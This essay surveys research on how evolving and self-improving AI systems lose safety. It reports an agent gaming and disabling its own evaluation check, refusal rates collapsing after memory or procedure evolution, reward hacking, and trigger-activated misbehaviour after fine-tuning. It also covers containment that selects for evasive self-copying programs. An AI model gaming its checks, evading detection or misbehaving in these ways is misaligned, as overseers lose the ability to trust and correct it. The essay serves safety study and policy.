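Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or working procedures.

The test of working procedures involved the most selection. It used AFlow, a method that searches for high-scoring procedures, to improve a programming agent over 20 rounds. The agent refused 36.3 per cent of requests for harmful code before the search and 5.6 per cent afterwards, while the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The evolved procedure, which looked harmless, produced three answers and combined them into one. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might be a working attack instead of a harmless simulation. The search scored programming ability and not refusals, so it couldn't penalise this.

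Memory had a similar effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised what it had learned. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent when those summaries were added to its instructions. The researchers compared it only with the same agent without memory, so part of the drop may come from adding a lot of text about programming, regardless of its content.

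In another test, seven models read invented records of past cases and then handled a new one. In one case, a user had been shot, and the model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, which had worked well in the records. On average, the models acted against someone's interests in line with the records in 71.8 per cent of cases, and never acted that way without the records. Because the researchers wrote misleading records on purpose, the test shows how models use such records but not how often they would arise. In a simulation of customer service, though, a misleading record arose without being planted. The agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. Afterwards, it often gave refunds it shouldn't have.

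Changes to the weights reduced safety more gradually. Models that trained themselves on programming tasks they had written became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Tests of two of these models every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety over 200 steps.

The evidence about tools is the weakest of the four. Eight models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar but riskier task. They acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, but the researchers didn't test how often the same models would have acted unsafely if they had written a new tool for the second task.

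Apart from AFlow, these experiments mostly follow one agent as it changes, without selecting among competing variants. They are evidence that an agent can lose safety while it improves at other things, but weaker evidence that selection speeds up the loss. In a population, however, descendants could inherit the changed memory, tools or weights.

### Broad effects of narrow training

Training a model on a narrow flaw can make it misbehave more broadly, so a variant that writes careless code may be unreliable at more than programming. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, first released in 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security weakness. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers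 to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did so. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave such answers about half of the time after the same training.

The intention implied by the examples seems to have mattered more than the code. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, and neither did training on secure code.

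When breeding AI systems, developers may fine-tune new variants on the output of successful ones. If the successful variants cheated, their descendants could learn to misbehave in other ways too. Betley and colleagues cite a later study that found broad misbehaviour in models trained on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a model is scored. Another study found broad misbehaviour, at rates of up to 40 per cent, after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations.

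Occasional cheating might not be enough to produce the wider effect, though. In another study they cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, and a small amount of later training on harmless examples reduced it considerably. The main results also rest on answers to eight chosen questions, marked by another model, and the researchers caution that such answers may not predict real harm.

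Some of the fine-tuned models misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A test without the trigger would not detect this misbehavior, however many trials it included.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

Filtering the training data may not stop inheritance either. In an experiment reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one copy of a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted number, then fine-tuned another copy on the lists. That copy often named cats as its favourite animal.

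Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that this effect depends heavily on the training method. With adapters, it depended on their rank, the width of the two thin tables of added weights, and with full fine-tuning it disappeared. It also depended on whether the standing instructions were the same in training and testing. The table shows how often a version of Qwen2.5 mentioned wolves when asked about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

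| Standing instructions in training | Standing instructions in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | None | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.8% |

A preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for behaviour to spread. They couldn't determine whether the same limits apply to the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues also found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers.

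The conditions that favour the effect are likely to arise naturally in a population. Developers can make variants with little computation by using adapters, and they may well give all the variants the same standing instructions. A safety test that used different instructions would then miss most of the effect. It is less clear that a harmful trait would spread as easily as a preference for a particular animal. Betley and colleagues did produce misbehaviour by training on numbers from a model told to be "evil and misaligned", but the lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

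### What merging passes on

Merging creates a child model by combining its parents' weights. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that a single misaligned parent can dominate the safety behaviour of a merged model. The merged models produced more toxic text and were easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Their scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, so selecting on those scores alone wouldn't remove them.

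A merge can also weaken safety training even when neither parent model is bad. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when researchers merged each of two fine-tuned models with its own base model, which hadn't had that training, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merged models lost some restraint but didn't gain knowledge about weapons.

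The merging method also affects safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged selected layers to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. TIES-Merging, one of the methods behind the Japanese maths model described earlier, made Llama 2 safer after fine-tuning on maths problems, but made models more harmful in some other cases.

### Safety as part of selection

Developers could select for safety as well as performance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that this kind of selection can work quickly. But honesty is harder to observe than whether a fox bites, so developers need a test for it, and variants can game that test, as agent 114 did. The run that produced agent 114 still gives some support to selecting for safety, because it also produced agent 96.

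The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes one method that separates changes important for safety from conflicting changes that improve performance, and another that merges models to repair safety lost in fine-tuning. It advises developers to test whether a merged model is equally safe at different levels of ability, because an average can hide differences.

The way a developer combines safety and performance scores also affects which variants survive. Suppose one variant scores 90 for programming and 40 for safety, and another scores 70 and 55. The first has the higher average, 65 compared with 62.5, so selecting on the average would favor the less safe variant. If the developer excludes every variant that scores below 50 for safety, only the second survives. This minimum prevents the loss of safety in this case, but it adds no reward for improving safety beyond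 50.

However, a minimum standard works only as well as its test. Ofria's rule was such a standard. It excluded every mutant that tested as faster than its parent, and it ended up selecting for organisms that evaded the test.

Developers can also keep some tests out of selection and use them only to check the result. Zhang and colleagues did this for programming ability. The best agent they evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, while the first agent scored 14.2 per cent. The improvement was therefore not limited to the benchmark used for selection.

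They also hid the code that checks for invented tool use from the agents, and report that gaming was more common when the agents could see it. But hiding the code didn't stop agent 114 from gaming the check, and the score from the check still determined which agents became parents. The researchers discovered the gaming by looking at the agent's changes to its code, which is easier than looking at changes to billions of weights.

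A separate test loses its value if developers keep rerunning evolution until a variant passes, because the test then becomes part of selection. Suppose every run ends with a flawed variant, and the test misses the flaw 20 per cent of the time, independently in each run. If the developer starts again after each failure, the chance of approving a flawed variant within five runs is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent.

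Repairing agents afterwards has had limited success. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before self-training. A warning to check outside software for danger was much more effective, raising one model's refusals of malicious tools from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent, but the model still failed to refuse nearly a third. These measures were simple, so better ones may exist.

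### Control and open-ended search

In the cases so far, the developer has known what to select for, but open-ended search aims to keep producing new things that nobody specified, as natural evolution does. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what the experimenter ideally wants, what the algorithm actually rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary optimisation, the reward is usually a direct attempt to express what the experimenter wants, while in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce it. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results.

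The agents may also pursue something other than what they were selected for. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but where food is plentiful it contributes to obesity. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as bad. People can question their inherited drives and pursue justice or art instead of having as many children as possible, and they think much of what is valuable in human life depends on this freedom. I don't find this reassuring, because an AI system with similar freedom might also reject its developer's aims in favour of worse ones.

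Their central worry is that strict control may prevent the discoveries that make open-ended search worthwhile. They suggest having people choose which agents reproduce or change the incentives during a run, perhaps with a model of human preferences to save labour. They also propose research on how to search useful regions without ever testing a catastrophic variant. In a MAP-Elites grid, for example, the program would try to fill wanted cells without producing good solutions in forbidden ones. They make few confident recommendations and warn that interventions in complicated systems can go badly, as when people released cane toads in Australia.

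Later papers mostly develop these ideas without testing them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests borrowing reinforcement learning methods that limit risky exploration or large side effects. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints that work early may stop working as the system changes, so developers would have to keep updating them. Ofria's experience fits that argument, because each of his first two tests worked only until the organisms adapted.

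### What a population adds to the problem

Developers can't avoid the gap between score and intention just by giving up evolution, because training a single model by reward has the same problem. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree with users who are wrong.

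A population has more chances to find a loophole, just as 20 designs have more chances of containing a dangerous flaw than one. The difference from reward training is smaller than it seems, because reward training can also involve many thousands of attempts, and any successful cheating among them influences the weights.

The larger difference is that a flaw in a population can spread from one lineage to another through merging, shared tools or training on another variant's output. A flaw that affects the scoring system can also distort selection for every variant, as when one of GenProg's candidates deleted the answer files.

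However, a population can preserve alternatives. Agent 96 was still in the archive when agent 114 reached its perfect score, and the ancestry records showed which change had disabled the check. Someone training a single model can also save earlier versions, but they all come from one line and may already contain the beginnings of the same flaw.

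## Who controls which AI systems reproduce

In the experiments so far, people chose the score that their software used to select which variants reproduced. A badly chosen score could do harm, but the developer could change it or end the run. Intervening would be much harder if AI systems could copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing the winners.

The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels name these two situations in *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026). In a *breeder scenario*, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from competition in an open environment, and human control erodes. Drawing on decades of experiments with digital evolution, they report that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very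 simple systems.

The competing lineages proposed under the Forethought essay would fit the breeder scenario if the developer allocated their computing time. They would be closer to an ecosystem if they could earn money and rent their own servers.

### Tierra, the Darwin Gödel Machine and open-weight models

Tierra is a clear case of ecosystem selection. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it around 1990 as a population of small programs that copied themselves within a computer's memory, sometimes with errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and nobody scored them. Short parasitic programs soon appeared that used their neighbours' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites.

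Tierra was still under human control in another sense, because it ran in a closed software environment that Ray could shut down. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay replying to Müller and colleagues, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that such systems are "open" only in that people don't intervene in the selection.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, is much closer to a breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues see it as a move towards an ecosystem, partly because the agents improve the same coding ability that produces later agents. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests, and that success on them largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right about the system Zhang and colleagues built, since the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents. But agent 114 disabled a check that contributed to its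 score, so an agent can influence selection before it has any control over reproduction.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy, fine-tune or merge them, and a popular variant may become the parent of many others. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry considers it a breeder scenario with many breeders, which was normal for most of the history of domestication. Thousands of people with different aims, and often no plan, produced dog breeds and medieval crop varieties. He adds that when breeders' aims differ, their lineages are less likely to all converge on one selfish type.

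Boudry seems right about reproduction, since each copy still exists only because a person decided to make it. But nobody controls the overall result. If 10,000 users each keep whichever variant refuses the fewest requests, refusals will become rare across the population, even if none of the users wanted that. Darwin called a similar process in farming unconscious selection. Breeders who kept their best animals gradually changed the breed without meaning to.

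| Case | Who sets the criteria | How copying happens | Whether someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Nobody | Programs copy themselves | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The researchers | The researchers' software runs it | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Many users separately | Users copy the weights | Not once the weights are public |
| Self-copying AI on the open internet (hypothetical) | Nobody | AI systems copy themselves | Perhaps not |

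### Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that ordinary competition is enough to make AI dangerous. Hendrycks (2024) condenses the argument into three claims in his slides for a course on AI safety:

1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
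3. Future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

The second claim is based on competition among companies and governments, which try to beat their rivals by adopting the most effective agents available and handing over more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. Animals sometimes evolve altruism towards relatives or towards partners who can return a favour, but he thinks neither condition is likely to hold between humans and much more capable AI systems.

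The conclusion is firmer than the premises allow, since the second premise is only that natural selection "may" be a dominant force. A more serious problem, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), is that the meaning of "natural selection" changes between the first premise and the second. AI development may well meet Lewontin's three conditions, but so does dog breeding. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures only when it is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

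Boudry and Friederich therefore compare current AI with domesticated animals. They consider an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so one that escapes and chooses its own mates has gone feral. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself. Companies also have good commercial reasons to want helpful, obedient systems.

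This reply is a convincing criticism of the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. It gives less reassurance about safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, and these would count as domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition could make AI dangerous without anyone intending it. Aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But they concede that AI has a far wider range of uses than a reactor, and that engineers understand its inner workings much less well. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but people may never find out that an AI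 gave them slightly biased advice.

### A simulated market that bred wrong answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how payment rules alone affect a population. Each run had 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

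One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. Another charged one unit for each token of output and nothing for mistakes, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a mutated copy of one of the five most profitable agents. A language model mutated each copy by rewriting the parent's instructions "with variation", without information about the market. In a third, neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose the new agents' parents at random.

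The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lines left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

The token market rewarded brevity, which destroyed accuracy because the model needs to write out its working to do this kind of arithmetic reliably. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. By the end, agents in this market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the other market had instructions to double-check their calculations.

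The neutral condition helps separate the effects of selection from those of mutation. Accuracy rose there too, though the change was not statistically significant, so some of the gain in the market with fines may have come from the rewriting model's tendency to write careful instructions. The collapse in the token market went against that tendency, so selection is a much more likely cause. Selection also removed most of the variety. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

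The agents had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know the payment rule, so they couldn't plan to save money at the customer's expense. The experiment therefore doesn't support Hendrycks's claim about selfishness, but it does support a weaker version of his worry, in which competition produces harmful traits nobody asked for. Boudry and Friederich could reply that people set the rule and chose a bad one. But even a customer who looks only at price doesn't want wrong answers, so human selection doesn't guarantee the traits the selectors want.

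How much this matters outside the simulation depends on whether customers check the work. A company whose agents got nine sums out of ten wrong would soon lose its customers, but nobody in the token market could leave. Pilgrim and colleagues describe their design as deliberately minimal and note that, in some fields, people can't or don't bother to check answers. They did not test a more realistic market that charged for both tokens and mistakes.

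### Breeding for intelligence

Unlike Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues don't claim that AI systems already evolve in the dangerous way. They mainly argue that the domestication of animals gives false reassurance about AI, because AI developers select for different traits than animal breeders do. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about their paper, explains that breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't affect human control, such as the taste of milk or the colour of fur, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans control animals.

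Boudry's counterexample is chess engines. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and the best are now far stronger than any human player, yet they are as easy to switch off as ever. He argues that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for power or survival, which would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The example refutes the claim that any increase in ability makes a system harder to control, but it is weak evidence about general agents. Chess engines get better at choosing moves, and no chess move can copy a file or deceive an operator. A programming agent practises skills that also help it get around restrictions. The OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face are a better comparison, and they were clearly harder to contain than a chess engine, whether or not they had anything like a desire for power.

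If ability and resistance to control are correlated in AI systems, as token use and accuracy were in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, selecting for one will also increase the other. No study described here has measured that correlation. Even if the correlation is strong, a developer could select for ability and against resistance at the same time, as long as the tests detect resistance.

Müller and colleagues also object that selection continues after a company releases a model. Social media platforms may favour variants that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour ones that evade filters. Boudry accepts this but blames the harm on people with bad aims, as with addictive cigarettes, rather than on blind evolution. This distinction is reasonable for explaining the harm and deciding whom to blame, but it matters less to a victim of fraud or to a company that relied on its original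 model staying docile.

### How imperfect containment selects for evasion

The other main argument of Müller and colleagues is that measures to contain AI systems that are already replicating will select for systems that can circumvent them, unless the measures are completely effective. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a million self-copying programs are at large and 100 of them are hard to detect. Each day, a scanner deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary programs and half of the hard-to-detect ones, and then every survivor copies itself once.

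| | Ordinary | Hard to detect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| After day 1 | 19,998 | 100 | 20,098 |
| After day 2 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| After day 3 | 8 | 100 | 108 |

The scanner has eliminated more than 99.9 per cent of the programs in three days, but the hard-to-detect type has grown from 0.01 to 93 per cent of the population. At this rate, the scanner will never get rid of it.

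The example also shows that containment doesn't have to be perfect, contrary to what Müller and colleagues suggest. If the scanner deleted 60 per cent of the hard-to-detect programs each day, their numbers would fall by a fifth daily until none were left. A measure can work if it removes every type faster than that type replicates. But mutation may keep producing types that are even harder to detect. In support of this part of the argument, Boudry notes that humans have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

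Ofria's organisms, which replicated slowly only in his tests, are a real case of the same process. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so this deception can't explain how the selfishness arose. A truly Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up gradually over many generations without designers stopping it, and Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect that. Ofria's organisms did gradually evolve a way to evade his tests without any selfish intentions. However, they copied themselves automatically, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when a developer decides on every copy.

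Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous, and thinks it will probably exist at some point, through an accident or a malicious release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He mentions that prehistoric humans did hunt some large animals to extinction, but thinks this exception doesn't apply because feral AI would face other AI systems as well as people. The comparison with parasites is a reason to doubt that feral AI would cause human extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt lesser disasters, since plagues have killed large parts of human populations without wiping them out.

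### Rare failures and precaution

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an earlier version of Boudry's case, argued that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Boudry then published a condensed version as a *PNAS* commentary in July 2026. Müller and colleagues replied that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures and because a more useful system is often less controllable. They also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They see this copying as a possible route to an ecosystem scenario, but not yet as a result of evolution.

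They also appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Rio wording doesn't require this, and it leaves room to reject a measure that costs too much.

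In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry criticizes the precautionary principle for counting the risks of a technology but not the benefits lost by restricting it. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and the suspension of a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused more often. But he accepts that a version aimed at preventing catastrophes may be justified when the harm would be extreme and irreversible.

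On testing, Boudry replies that breeders always selected animals by their outward traits, without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but their failures were usually small and slow to spread. A dog that bites one person in ten years harms one person, whereas a developer can put a model with an equally rare fault on a million servers in a day.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than it appears from their exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over reproduction. They disagree more about how close the danger is and how much ordinary breeding adds to it.

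### Whether evolutionary language hides responsibility

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, dislikes biological metaphors for systems that people engineer. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, she argues that the power to engineer something brings a kind of responsibility that nobody has for natural evolution. Bryson (2015) had earlier rejected the claim that robot intelligence is mostly evolved. She wrote that engineers carefully designed by far the greater part of it and sometimes left a few settings for a genetic algorithm to finish, which she did not count as evolution. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, raises a related concern that describing AI as a non-human species may affect how the public understands these systems.

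Bryson's description of robots fits language models less well, because their abilities come mostly from training rather than hand-written design. Tuning by a genetic algorithm also does count as evolution under Lewontin's conditions. But her point about responsibility still holds. "The agents evolved to accept harmful requests" makes the result sound like a natural event. It is clearer to say that the developers selected for programming scores and did not test refusals, because that identifies a decision they could have made differently.

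Her objection applies most directly to the breeder scenario, where one developer chooses the score, the parents and the stopping point. Responsibility is harder to assign when twenty open-weight users have each in turn made a small change to a variant, because someone would first need to know what those changes were.

### Rana and Singh's records and release rules

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators can't use it until someone turns it into things they can check. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

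- whether it can replicate or create new instances autonomously;
- whether instructions, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and pass to later instances;
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools;
- whether rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, survival or successful evasion select among the variants;
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or the procedures of an institution.

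Any deliberately bred population has inheritance, variation and selection, so these three of the five properties don't distinguish a careful breeding programme from a reckless one. The other two, autonomous replication and outside access, are more informative because they determine whether the population could continue without its breeder. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but don't say how much of each property is too much.

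Their release rules are more definite. A system should not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It should run in a sandbox, with independent logs of its high-risk actions. Developers should specify shutdown tests in advance, to check that the system still accepts correction in conditions unlike its training. Each variant should carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke. Servers would check the signature before running the variant, so revoking it would stop the variant on every server that checks. Someone who has downloaded open weights can remove the check, so revocation works much better when the breeder keeps the weights private.

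Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep *lineage records* of instructions, memory, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. If a fault turns up in one variant, the records would show which others might have inherited it.

How useful this is depends on how the developer breeds the variants. Suppose a population has 50 variants, and someone finds a serious fault in one from an earlier generation. If every variant has a single parent, the faulty one will have on average one descendant in any later generation, unless selection favours its line. If the developer uses recombination, with two parents drawn at random for every variant, the faulty line spreads much further. When a share *s* of one generation descends from the faulty variant, the share in the next is about 1 − (1 − *s*)². Starting from one variant in 50, or 2 per cent, the share reaches about 48 per cent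 after five generations and 99 per cent after eight, provided the line doesn't die out early.

A rule to withdraw every descendant would then mean withdrawing the whole population. Most descendants might not have the fault, because merging can dilute or remove a parent's traits. The developer would need to use the records to find likely carriers, then test them for the fault. Keeping some lineages separate would make recalls smaller but allow fewer useful combinations.

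### Testing 50 variants over 20 generations

A developer who replaces all 50 variants in each of 20 generations has 1,000 variants to test. At the earlier figure of 3,000 trials per variant, ruling out failure rates above one in 1,000 takes 3 million trials in total. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes 3 billion. At a hypothetical one cent per trial, which is low for an agent task, the totals are $30,000 and $30 million.

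Those figures give 95 per cent confidence about each variant separately, but the more variants there are, the more likely it is that a flawed one will pass. If 100 of the 1,000 variants have a flaw that makes them fail once in 1,000 requests, about five will still pass 3,000 trials. Even if all 1,000 had the flaw, running 9,900 trials on each would reduce the chance that any passed to about 5 per cent. Correcting for the number of variants in this way raises the total to 9.9 million trials, a much smaller increase than looking for rarer failures would require.

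Variants that work together also need to be tested together. Fifty variants form 1,225 pairs, or 24,500 over 20 generations, not counting larger groups. Some checks also need people. Researchers caught agent 114 by looking at its changes, and reviewing 1,000 variants for half an hour each would take 500 hours, about three months of full-time work.

A developer can reduce the burden by running short tests on every variant and full tests only on those that might go into service. Running 3,000 trials on each of five finalists takes 15,000 trials instead of 3 million. But a flaw that entered in the second generation might go unnoticed until the twentieth, when all five finalists could have it. Full tests every few generations would catch some flaws earlier, and lineage records would show which generation to return to.

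### Modified models under EU rules

Rana and Singh complain that current rules focus on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, and don't identify when it becomes a population of persistent, changeable agents. The European Union's treatment of modified models is an example. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, among other things. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

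Cheap variants fall far below that threshold. In the earlier example, each round of fine-tuning cost 1 per cent as much as the original training. If it also used 1 per cent as much computation, one variant would use about a thirty-third of the threshold amount. Even if a regulator added up all the rounds in a variant's ancestry, a lineage of 20 generations would reach only 20 per cent of the original training computation. The full programme of 1,000 variants would use ten times the original computation without any single variant crossing the threshold. Adapters and merges usually need even less computation than fine-tuning.

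The threshold spares small companies a provider's duties after every minor adjustment, which is sensible for most modifications. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training GPT-4o on Betley and colleagues' small set of insecure code, for instance, made it misbehave well beyond programming. To catch such changes, a regulator would have to examine each variant's behaviour and ancestry as well as the computation used to make it.
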